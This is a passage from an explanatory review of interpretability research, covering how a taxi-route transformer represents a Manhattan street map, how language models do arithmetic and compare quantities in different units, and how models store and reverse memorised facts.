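They then moved the taxi by editing the activations. Suppose that it is at X, one move from its destination D, and that another intersection T is also one move from D but in a different direction. The edit at layer 11 is

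h ← h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

If the network uses this representation, it should now choose the move that leads from T to D. It did so in 93 percent of 200 cases, compared with none without an edit and 8 percent when the edit used random intersections. In a larger set covering 4,202 intersections, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 percent of the intersections. This evidence is stronger than the evidence from the edits for "above" and "left", because a direction that merely favored T's legal moves could not reliably select the one that leads to D.

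An intersection's direction also encodes the legal moves from it. The researchers converted each intersection's average vector at layer 31 into move probabilities, using the network's own final step. For 99.4 percent of intersections, the moves that received more than 1 percent probability were exactly the legal ones.

A list of exits is still not a map, because it does not contain where each exit leads. Two tests looked for that information:

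- **Steering.** The researchers inserted an intersection's direction into an otherwise averaged prompt, supplied a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most at the next position. Among 4,516 candidates, it was the correct neighbour for 76.6 percent of 8,934 streets and among the top five for 93.3 percent.
- **Probing.** For each of the eight compass moves, they trained a linear probe to predict, from the activations during an ordinary ride, which intersection that move would reach. At intersections left out of the probes' training, 89.2 percent of predictions were right, including those for moves that the taxi did not take.

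The steering result is the more direct evidence, since there the network computes the next intersection by itself.

### Keeping track of position and direction

The network appears to work out its position from its own recent position estimates rather than from the full list of moves each time. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing the position information at all earlier points reduced decoding accuracy from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. Keeping it for only the last six moves gave 91.7 percent accuracy, and keeping it for the last twenty gave 99.2 percent. Removing the information about which moves the taxi had taken had little effect.

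To choose among legal moves, it uses what Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas call a goal compass. They sorted positions into 16 groups by the bearing θ_b of the destination and calculated each group's average activation μ_b, after removing differences between intersections. Two sums then define a plane:

v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

The angle of an activation within this plane gives the bearing of the destination, with a median error of 18 degrees. When the researchers changed the angle, the taxi travelled in the direction they chose, with a similar error. When they removed the plane, over 99 percent of moves remained legal, but the taxi reached only 23 percent of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94 percent. This suggests that the model uses partly separate mechanisms to make legal moves and to find the destination.

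Another edit produced routes of a kind that the training data hardly contains. The network was trained on random walks, and its successful routes averaged 3.7 times the shortest possible length. The researchers found a single direction by comparing rides that stop at the destination with rides that pass through it. Subtracting this direction reduced the average to 1.26 times the shortest length, while the share of rides ending at the destination fell only from 95 to 89 percent. A network that had only memorised wandering routes would be unlikely to produce nearly direct ones after such a small change.

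### How a good map produces illegal moves

The random pairs used to reconstruct the map are harder than those in the training data, with a median distance of 32 moves compared with 9. When the researchers generated such rides again, the network reached the destination in 81 percent of them and made an illegal move in 8.5 percent. In the rest, it stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves.

The illegal moves arise from superposition. The network has a direction for each of more than 4,500 intersections, but 244 dimensions contain 90 percent of the variation among them, and the angle between an intersection and its nearest neighbour in this space is 48 degrees on average. (The nearest neighbour here is the one with the most similar direction, which may be far away in Manhattan.)

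Let w be the strength of the signal for the true intersection T. The reading for any other intersection n is then approximately

r_n = w cos(θ_nT) + noise_n

where θ_nT is the angle between the two directions. At 48 degrees, the cosine is 0.67. With a signal of 440, which is about normal in moderately difficult rides, the most similar intersection reads 295, so noise would have to make up a gap of 145. With a signal of 171, the gap is only 56, which is about the size of typical noise. Even unrelated intersections become a threat at this level. Each one has a gap of about 160, but there are thousands, and the largest of thousands of noise values is several times the typical one.

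The signal is weaker when the destination is further away, when many other directions lie close to that of the current intersection, and when the route so far is improbable. Replacing only the destination token with that of a more distant destination weakened the signal in 87 percent of cases. Noise grows with the number of moves already taken. The signal normally grows too, but it drops sharply in rides that have lasted at least 60 moves and are still at least 20 moves from the destination. Such states make up 0.1 percent of ordinary rides and 5.4 percent of the harder ones, but 57 percent of the departures from the map occurred in them.

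Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas sorted 1,681 illegal moves by what the activations contained just before each move. In 25 percent, the most active intersection was a wrong one whose direction was partly similar to the true one's. In another 24 percent, the true intersection was still the most active, but weaker activity for wrong intersections made an illegal move probable. In 29 percent, the signal had collapsed, and the most active intersection was practically unrelated to the true one. Another 16 percent coincided with a feature that promotes giving up and stopping early. In most of the rest, the network gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.001, but sampling picked one anyway.

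Editing the activations confirmed the explanation. Weakening the signal and adding noise in healthy states caused illegal moves. In states about to produce an illegal move, removing the noise at layer 18 cut the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 percent, depending on the kind of failure. Random edits of the same size reduced it much less.

### Why many slips do no harm

The network can lose track of the taxi's position and still make a legal move. Suppose the taxi is at a corner where only north and south are open, but the most active direction in the network's activations corresponds to a different corner with the same two exits. Whichever of those exits the network chooses is also legal at the real corner. On the next move, the network can use the window of earlier positions to correct its estimate.

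This happens often because intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions. The map contains 104 sets of legal moves, and 91 percent of intersections have directions closer to their own set's average than to any other set's. When the network mistakes one intersection for another and then recovers, the two typically have exactly the same exits. When a partly similar intersection caused an illegal move, the overlap in exits was about a third.

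In their later experiments on lily pads and Othello, Vafa and colleagues took this kind of grouping as a sign that a network had learned legal moves instead of the underlying state. The grouping is just as clear in the taxi network, but individual intersections remain distinguishable. A score that only measures whether a network treats states with the same legal moves alike cannot tell these two cases apart.

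The order of events in training helps explain how the two properties are related. The researchers measured both at several points while training a smaller random-walk network. After 3,000 updates, the network had the right set of legal moves for 98 percent of intersections, but only 22 percent of intersections could be decoded with at least 90 percent accuracy. By the end of training, after 300,000 updates, that share had risen to over 99 percent. The network seems to have learned which intersections share the same legal moves before it learned to distinguish the individual intersections.

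The grouping may persist because the last layers have to convert a position into legal moves, which is easier if intersections with the same exits share part of their direction. Protection from slips could be a by-product. Testing this would require comparing networks that decode positions equally well but differ in how strongly they group them.

### Repairing the position signal

If the map is sound but the position signal is faulty, supplying the correct position should help. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas calculated the taxi's true intersection from its moves and added the direction for that intersection at layer 11 after every move.

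| Test | Without repair | With repair | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides between random pairs that stay on the map | 91.5% | 97.3% | about two thirds |
| Successful rides with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | about a quarter |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | about a third |

The unrepaired network completed detour rides more often here than in the original study, where the figure was 51 percent. The improvement from the repair supports the explanation, but over a quarter of detour rides still failed, as did almost a third of the compression pairs. Some detour rides fail by stopping at the wrong intersection. This happened in 11 percent of rides in a larger run without the repair, while another 26 percent made an illegal move. The direction added by the repair also promotes the true intersection's legal moves directly, which could account for part of the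 gain in legality. It is a less convincing explanation for why more rides reach their destination after detours.

Detours cause trouble mainly when they accumulate. A single forced move changed the signal and the noise no more than one of the network's own moves did. But the lowest-ranked move usually leads away from the destination, so forcing it repeatedly produces long, improbable rides that are still far from their end, and the signal is weak in those rides.

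A low compression score mostly meant that the network made errors later, on the long way to the destination, and not, as the test's logic suggests, that it had failed to recognise the intersection where both routes ended. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of routes and decoded the same, correct intersection at the end of both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. They then kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score was 0.983 for destinations 1 to 4 moves away and 0.167 for those at least 61 moves away, while illegal moves in the continuations rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand.

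A high compression score can also mislead. Very early in training, the smaller random-walk network scored 0.404, although only 1.8 percent of its rides stayed on the map. It scored that high because its continuations were wrong in the same way after both routes.

### Does a better map mean better driving?

The preprint compares the three original networks with two smaller ones from Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Both have 48 layers, like the large random-walk network, but a residual stream of 384 dimensions instead of 1,600. Both learned from the same random walks. One received ordinary next-token training. The other, called NextLat, also had to let a small auxiliary network predict its next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token:

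ĥ_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})

The aim is to make each vector contain everything needed to continue, so that the network relies less on searching back through the whole route.

| Network | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Street probe | Teleportation works in most cases | Rides that stay on the map | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 14.9% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
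| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1% | 12.2% | 16.9% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 88.5% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small, NextLat | 99.9% | 94.8% | 87.1% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The internal measurements and the behaviour agree when networks trained on the two kinds of data are compared. Networks with few decodable intersections almost never handle detours successfully, while those with nearly all intersections decodable usually do. This is consistent with a good internal map helping a network generalise, but five networks in two clusters cannot establish that, because the clusters also differ in training data. Random walks contain wrong turns and roundabout routes, which could improve both the map and the handling of detours without one causing the other.

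The low decoding figures for the shortest-path networks also depend on the decoding method. A linear probe identified the shortest-path network's current intersection correctly in 92 percent of cases, against 54 percent for the averaged directions. But the probe's directions worked less well for teleportation, succeeding in 20.5 percent of cases, against 35.5 percent for the averaged directions. So this network's activations do contain its position, but not in a form that the edits could use reliably.

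Among the three random-walk networks, the map does not predict behaviour. The large network decodes intersections as well as the small ones and responds best to teleportation, but it handles detours worst. The difference lies in how often the networks represent the wrong location. On rides between random pairs, a wrong intersection was the most active at 1.52 percent of steps in the large network, 0.56 percent in the small one and 0.24 percent in NextLat.

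The large network went through the data once, but both small networks went through it six times, because Teoh and colleagues had found that a single pass was not enough for performance to level off. The extra training may account for the entire gap, so this result does not show that small networks localise better.

During the small network's training, its decoding score on ordinary rides nearly reached the maximum while its ability to handle unfamiliar rides was still improving. Between updates 10,000 and 45,000, the share of well-decoded intersections rose from 71 to 98 percent, and success with detours rose from 29 to 59.5 percent. By the end of training, success with detours had reached 77 percent, while decoding could have gained at most two more points. This limits the score's usefulness as an indicator of how well a network models its world, the purpose for which the preprint recommends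 it. The rate of slips on difficult rides is more informative, but measuring it requires having such rides to test on.

The compression score is no better at predicting how well a network handles detours. Teoh and colleagues trained four small networks with different objectives and tested them with random detours instead of adversarial ones. The network trained on next-token prediction had a compression score of 0.65 and completed 85 percent of routes with detours. A network trained to predict the next several tokens separately scored 0.64 and 95 percent, one trained to predict them jointly scored 0.32 and 87 percent, and one trained with NextLat scored 0.71 and 95 percent. The jointly trained network thus had about half the compression score of the next-token network but did no worse with detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*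 (2026) reports that predicting several tokens raised compression on the Manhattan routes, which it did not do in Teoh's tests, so it is also unclear how the training objective affects the score.

### What the dispute is about

Vafa and colleagues judge whether a network has recovered a world model by its outputs. After every possible route, it must accept exactly the continuations that the map allows. The random-walk network fails this test, and the findings about its internals don't change that. Their practical warning about ordinary tests also holds. Three networks almost always made legal moves in those tests, but when rides were heavily disrupted, one failed on between a third and a half of them and the other two failed on all of them.

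The inference from bad routes to a bad map does not hold for the random-walk network. Its activations represent nearly all intersections and most of the streets between them, and editing the position they represent changes the network's moves as the map requires. It therefore has a world model in the same sense as Othello-GPT. The inference may well be right for the two networks trained on shortest paths, since the same methods recovered little of the map from them.

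Vafa and colleagues presented their study in the main track of NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed conference, while the internal analysis is a recent preprint. Its code and the networks are public, so others can check it. They could also test its explanation directly. If the network fails because training almost never included long rides to distant destinations, adding such rides to the random walks should remove most of the illegal moves but hardly change the decoded map, which is already almost complete.

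## How language models do arithmetic and compare quantities

Othello-GPT and the taxi networks each learned one small world from data made for the purpose. General language models learn arithmetic from their training text, which contains many sums and presumably some explanations of how to add. The method taught in school is to add the digits column by column from the right, carrying one whenever a column reaches ten. It is exact and works for numbers of any length, so a network that had learned it should do about as well on unfamiliar sums as on familiar ones.

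### Locating the circuit

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models do arithmetic internally: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt was an unfinished equation with two numbers and one operator, such as "226 − 68 =". The numbers ranged from 0 to 300, and every number and answer was a single token.

To find the components that contribute to the answer, researchers replaced the output of each attention head and MLP layer, one at a time, with its output for another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and averaged the effects over many prompts. If a component contributes, replacing its output lowers the probability of the original answer, 158, and raises that of the other prompt's answer, 38.

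In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. The model used three heads for all four operators, and each copied information about one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the equals sign. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards then combined this information. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only from that point on.

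To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average output. By their measure, the circuit kept 96 percent of the full model's performance. The measure compares the correct answer's score with the highest score of any token, so a circuit can come close to 100 percent and still rank a wrong answer first.

In each MLP layer, about 200 neurons (the layer's individual units), or 1.5 percent, were enough to keep the measure high. About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operator were specific to that operator.

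### Heuristic neurons

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activity for all pairs of numbers. Many plots showed simple patterns, which they sorted into five types:

- Range neurons are active when one of the numbers or the result lies in a certain range. One of them responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180.
- Remainder neurons are active when a number leaves a particular remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
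- Digit-pattern neurons are active when certain digits match, for example when the result has a 6 in the tens place.
- Identical-operand neurons are active when both numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons raise the score of 0.
- Multi-result neurons occur only in division and raise the scores of a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

Some of these neurons directly raise the scores of answers that fit. Others depend on only one of the two numbers and often supply a property that later layers can use.

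An algorithm assigned 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one type. For each rule, it compared the prompts that fit the rule with an equal number of prompts that activated the neuron most, and required the two sets to overlap by more than 60 percent. This test is strict for narrow rules but lenient for broad ones. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still overlap with that rule by about 50 percent.

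### One sum by hand

Suppose three neurons are active when a model computes 36 + 59. The first adds two points to the score of every answer from 70 to 100, and the second does the same for every answer from 90 to 120. The third adds two points to every answer that ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9.

| Answer | Range 70–100 | Range 90–120 | Ends in 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
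| 95 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 94 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 85 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 105 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The correct answer scores highest, although none of the three neurons identifies it on its own and no step carries a one. In general, the exact last digit and an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum are enough to determine the answer. If the estimate for 36 + 59 is 89, the nearest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 10 less than the correct sum of 95.

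### Removing the heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a heuristic matters for the prompts it fits by setting all its neurons to zero. If it does, removing the neurons for "the first number is even", for instance, should hurt performance more on 226 − 68 than on 227 − 68. Averaged over the heuristics, accuracy on fitting prompts fell by 29 percentage points from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other prompts.

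A bag of heuristics should produce a partial drop like this, because several rules support each answer. Some neurons also fail to respond to prompts that fit their rule. In a second experiment, the researchers removed neurons for each prompt from all the heuristics that fit it. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from other heuristics.

A sum's numbers and result therefore indicate which neurons the model relies on to solve it, but they are much less useful for explaining which sums it gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. On average, the incorrect ones had more fitting neurons, and the combined contribution of those neurons to the correct answer was only slightly weaker.

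The heuristics do not seem to have replaced an earlier method during training. The researchers examined public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest at which it did arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons developed gradually. At a given checkpoint, the neurons from that set that were already present accounted on average for 79 percent of the total contribution of heuristic neurons. At every checkpoint, removing 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics fit the problem brought accuracy close to zero.

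### Numbers as positions on dials

A study of two of the same models describes addition as one geometric operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number a are close to a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

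Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and that position repeats every T numbers. Adding the linear term a arranges the numbers in a helix.

Adding on a dial means turning the hand by the first number and then by the second. For 36 + 59, the hand on the ten-mark dial stops at 6 and then, after 59 more steps, at 5. The hand on the hundred-mark dial ends at 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the hundred-mark dial but 36 degrees apart on the ten-mark dial, so the hundred-mark dial gives the approximate size of the sum and the ten-mark dial distinguishes 95 from 94 and 96. The straight-line term can distinguish 95 from 195.

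Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses these positions. They gave the model a sum and replaced its activations for the first number with those the helix predicts for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21 points. Using the model's real activations for the new number raised it by 8.34, and using a general-purpose summary with as many dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers also worked for the other 20 percent, while one fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect.

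In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy both helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the rotation itself. It would require something like

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which multiplies values from the two numbers, and they did not find where or how the model does this. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum also explained less of the answer, and they think it likely that this model uses a modified method.

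They suggest that models use circles because a straight line would require too much precision. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, which still leaves a typical error of about 1.6. Adding by position on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20 percent of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 percent right.

### Two descriptions of the same neurons

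The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 5 has a response that repeats every ten numbers, so it can take its input from the ten-mark dial. A range neuron can take its input from the hundred-mark dial and the straight line. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reports that Zhou and colleagues had earlier found a similar division in a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, where slow waves approximate the size of the answer and fast waves handle remainders. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of a larger mechanism.

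The accounts differ over how the model combines the last digits, a step that nobody has isolated. It might use a true rotation, which would treat every pair of last digits in the same way, or a hundred separate rules, one for each ordered pair. Both would produce the same output. With separate rules, however, the model could be much less reliable on some pairs than on others, so an experimenter could look for errors that cluster on a pair such as 7 + 8, whatever the tens digits are.

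GPT-J's errors fit both descriptions. The model got 19.5 percent of the sums wrong. When the wrong answer was a number, it was ten too low in 45.7 percent of cases and ten too high in 27.9 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, but answers that were ten too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. They trace the errors to the final step, where neurons raise the scores of answers ten apart, so 85 and 105 also score well when the correct answer is 95. This mechanism explains the typical size of the errors, but not which sums go wrong.

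### The same addition features in a citation and a table

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024, does addition. They trained a 30-million-feature substitute for the model's MLPs, traced which features influenced one another on a given prompt, and tested the result by changing those features in the original model. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are cases where it worked.

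*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced two pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One combined "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other used a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the pathways give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the one, which did not match the traced pathways.

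The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, the model had to predict that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45, since earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. In a table of business costs, each amount was the previous one plus a fixed step. In a list of references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

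Lindsey and colleagues tested the last case by replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but they also activated later features that led to 27.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports similar reuse in Llama-3.1-8B for questions about hours, days and months. To find the month four months after November, the model adds 11 and 4 as ordinary numbers to get 15, then converts 15 to the third month, March. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic can instead count directly around a cycle of twelve. The study isolated 28 neurons that write to the periodic number features in Llama-3.1-8B's calculation, and it does not claim that other models work the same way.

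### Reuse and generality

A mechanism that works in many contexts may still handle few inputs. A times table that stops at 12 × 12 is useful in a shop, a kitchen and a classroom, but it doesn't give 13 × 14. Conversely, a network could add numbers of any length correctly, but only when they appear in a format it was trained on.

The Claude results make it more likely that the model can add in an unfamiliar context, such as a new kind of table, if it recognises that it should add and which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises this. If it failed to, it would give wrong answers even if the addition features worked perfectly. Giving the model the same sum in words or in another notation would test that step.

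Whether the features amount to a general procedure depends on how many pairs of digits they cover. There are only 55 pairs if order does not matter. Table entries for all of them would give the last digit of any sum, however long the numbers. Together they would form an exact rule made of narrow parts, like the 91 neurons that each track one cell in the Sudoku network. The rough pathway does not extend to longer numbers in the same way. For two-digit numbers, it must estimate a sum of about 100 to within 5. For ten-digit numbers, it would need the same precision for a sum of about ten billion.

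### Comparing quantities with units

When two quantities are in different units, the smaller quantity can have the larger number. Sasaki and colleagues tested how models deal with this by asking questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. The questions covered lengths and masses in metric units, lengths in imperial units, and mixtures of the two systems.

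For quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂ and unit sizes s₁ and s₂, the correct answer depends on the sign of

margin = log₁₀(r₁/r₂) + log₁₀(s₁/s₂)

In the example, the first term is log₁₀(110/1.2) = 1.96 and the second is log₁₀(1/100) = −2. The margin is their sum, −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. In every model, accuracy was high for large margins and fell as the margin approached zero. An exact conversion with a little noise would fail on the same questions, so this pattern alone is not evidence that the models use heuristics.

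To find out what the models respond to, the researchers measured how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other. They then tried to predict this preference with weighted sums of different cues, fitted on 20,000 comparisons and tested on 5,000 others. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths:

| Cues in the weighted sum | R², all comparisons | R², margins within ±0.2 |
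|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact number difference and unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Whether each difference exceeds various thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| All heuristic cues together | 0.886 | 0.687 |

Two crude facts, which number is larger and which unit is larger, account for most of the variation in the model's preference on the hardest comparisons. They also predict specific errors. In "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m", the number favours the first quantity and the unit favours the second. A model that used only these two cues would choose the same side both times and get one question wrong. It would answer "30 m or 20 cm" correctly, because both cues favour the first quantity. The models must also use the size of the differences to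 some extent, because the cues conflict in the same way in "9,000 cm or 0.01 m", and accuracy is high at such large margins.

The low scores in the table's first row are weaker evidence against exact conversion than they look. Suppose a model converted perfectly and always preferred the right answer by the same amount, and the true margins were spread evenly between −6 and 6. The straight line that best predicted the model's preference from the true margin would have an R² of 0.75 overall and 0.05 for margins within ±0.2, fairly close to the measured values.

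The high score for the two crude cues near the boundary is better evidence. When two lengths are almost equal but in different units, the cues always conflict and do not determine which length is greater, so they could not predict the preferences of a model that converted units perfectly. They could for pairs in the same unit, where the larger number is the right answer. The pattern was weaker in one of the five unit settings, where the cues explained 14 percent of what the true margin left unexplained, compared with 40 to 47 percent in the other four.

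The threshold cues are harder to interpret because enough of them can add up to a general rule, like the latitude detectors in the city example. A threshold at every power of ten would be enough for metric lengths, whose units differ by whole powers of ten, but not for feet and inches, because their ratio, 12, is not a power of ten.

### What the interventions leave open

Sasaki and colleagues also edited the activations. They used distributed alignment search to find separate sets of directions for the number difference and the unit difference. They then replaced the number difference with its value from a second prompt and the unit difference with its value from a third. At the four layers for which they give exact figures, Qwen3-4B-Base gave the answer predicted from the new values in about 88 to 94 percent of cases, where chance is 50 percent. Edits based on other variables, such as each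 quantity's size on a common scale, produced the predicted answer less often.

These edits support the claim that the model handles numbers and units as two separate differences, but they do not show that it handles them crudely. The researchers predicted each answer by adding the two exact differences, which gives the true margin, so a model that calculated both precisely and added them would pass the same test. The evidence for crude cues comes from the weighted sums, which describe the model's preferences but not how it computes them.

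Sasaki and colleagues warn that their methods and findings do not uniquely identify the mechanism. Their weighted sums could miss interactions between cues, and they did not trace the neurons and attention heads involved. They also looked at sample outputs from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm by converting the first to 45.97 mm. Writing out the conversion replaces one difficult comparison with two easier steps, whatever mechanism the model uses for each step.

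### Longer numbers and unfamiliar units

The heuristics Nikankin and colleagues describe raise the scores of single answer tokens. An answer that spans several tokens would need more heuristics or some way to pass information between its parts, so on their account models should struggle with longer numbers unless they have an additional mechanism, though the team did not test this. They also caution that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently, since the method taught in school depends on separate digits.

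The dial account leads to a similar expectation. In GPT-J, the representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only additions of numbers below 100. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of these right, but only 23 percent of the additions in Nikankin and colleagues' test, which went up to 300. Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent and 30 percent. The drop suggests that these two models' method does not extend far, but part of the drop may come from the prompts, since Kantamneni and Tegmark added an instruction that they found improved accuracy. The newer Llama3-8B got 97 percent right on the wider range.

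For much longer numbers, a model cannot avoid carrying, because it writes its answer from left to right. Suppose that a model reads digits in groups of three and adds 4,618 and 3,385. It writes the 8 of 8,003 first, so it must already have computed that 618 + 385 exceeds 1,000. An internal estimate of 998 instead of 1,003 would make it write 7. *Close enough?* describes work by Wen and colleagues that attributes such errors in ten-digit addition to noise, which pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary and tends to make the result off by one. GPT-J's two-digit errors, by contrast, were mostly off by ten.

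An exact procedure for comparing quantities in different units would need only the size of each unit. If a prompt defined a "tarn" as 40 cm, a model that converted quantities could work out that 3 tarns (120 cm) is longer than 100 cm. A model that relied on learned associations would have none for the tarn and would probably choose 100 cm because its number is larger. Sasaki and colleagues used only common units, so their results do not distinguish between these possibilities. Accuracy tended to be lower for comparisons between metric and imperial units than for those within one system. This fits a reliance on familiar pairs of units, but conversions between systems also involve more awkward ratios, so a noisy exact procedure might make more errors on them too.

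## Stored facts and what models can derive from them

To decide whether 3 tarns are longer than 100 cm, a model needs the length of a tarn and a way to compare lengths. The arithmetic studies put the numbers in the prompt, but many other questions require a model to retrieve facts from its weights. A model that can reproduce a fact in one sentence may still fail to use it in another.

### The reversal curse

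Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, demonstrated this with facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact. For one group of celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another it always came after. A third group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The researchers then asked about the first two groups in both orders, using new wordings. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave these percentages of correct answers:

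| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 percent is lower than the 96.7 percent partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. In the reverse direction, when given a description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Other model sizes and a larger dataset made no difference. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt, so the failure lies in what the model stores during training.

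The training task may explain why a model can learn a fact in one order and fail to recall it in the other. Training a model to predict what follows "Daphne Barrington is the director of" adjusts its weights to produce the film after the name, but not the name after the film.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it named 79 percent of the parents. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded 33 percent of the time. These figures understate the gap, because they asked the second question only about the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had named the parent. This experiment is less conclusive than the first because outsiders don't know how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training text, and later training may have discouraged the model from revealing information about private people. However, Llama-1 models without such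 later training had a similar gap.

The effect depends on how a model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, on a task of this kind. GLM scored about 80 percent and Llama 0. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. A sentence about the invented composer Uriah Hawthorne would also appear as "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. The method supplies the missing direction for each fact, but it does not give the model a general rule that "A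 is B" implies "B is A".

### Memorised facts that questions cannot reach

Models can fail to answer questions about facts they have memorised, even in the direction they were trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of these people. The models had memorised the biographies with over 99 percent accuracy, but they answered practically no questions about the other half correctly. Even a model with about 7,000 weights per person, trained on each person's biography 1,350 times, failed in this way. When varied versions of the biographies were added to the original training text, the fine-tuned models were largely able to answer questions about the other half.

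A model can complete a biography by associating each detail with the words before it. A question gives only the name, so the model must be able to retrieve the detail from the name alone. Varied biographies presumably encourage this because the same words no longer precede the detail every time. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a related condition for a much simpler network. Fine-tuning must cover enough of the combinations of relation and wording under which the network first stored its facts, though it need not revisit every fact.

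### Chaining two facts

A direct test of whether consequences follow from stored facts needs full control over what a network has seen. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, therefore invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. Two facts form a chain when the first ends where the second begins:

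(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⟹ (h, r₁, r₂, t)

If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, which does not appear in the question "When was Barack's wife born?"

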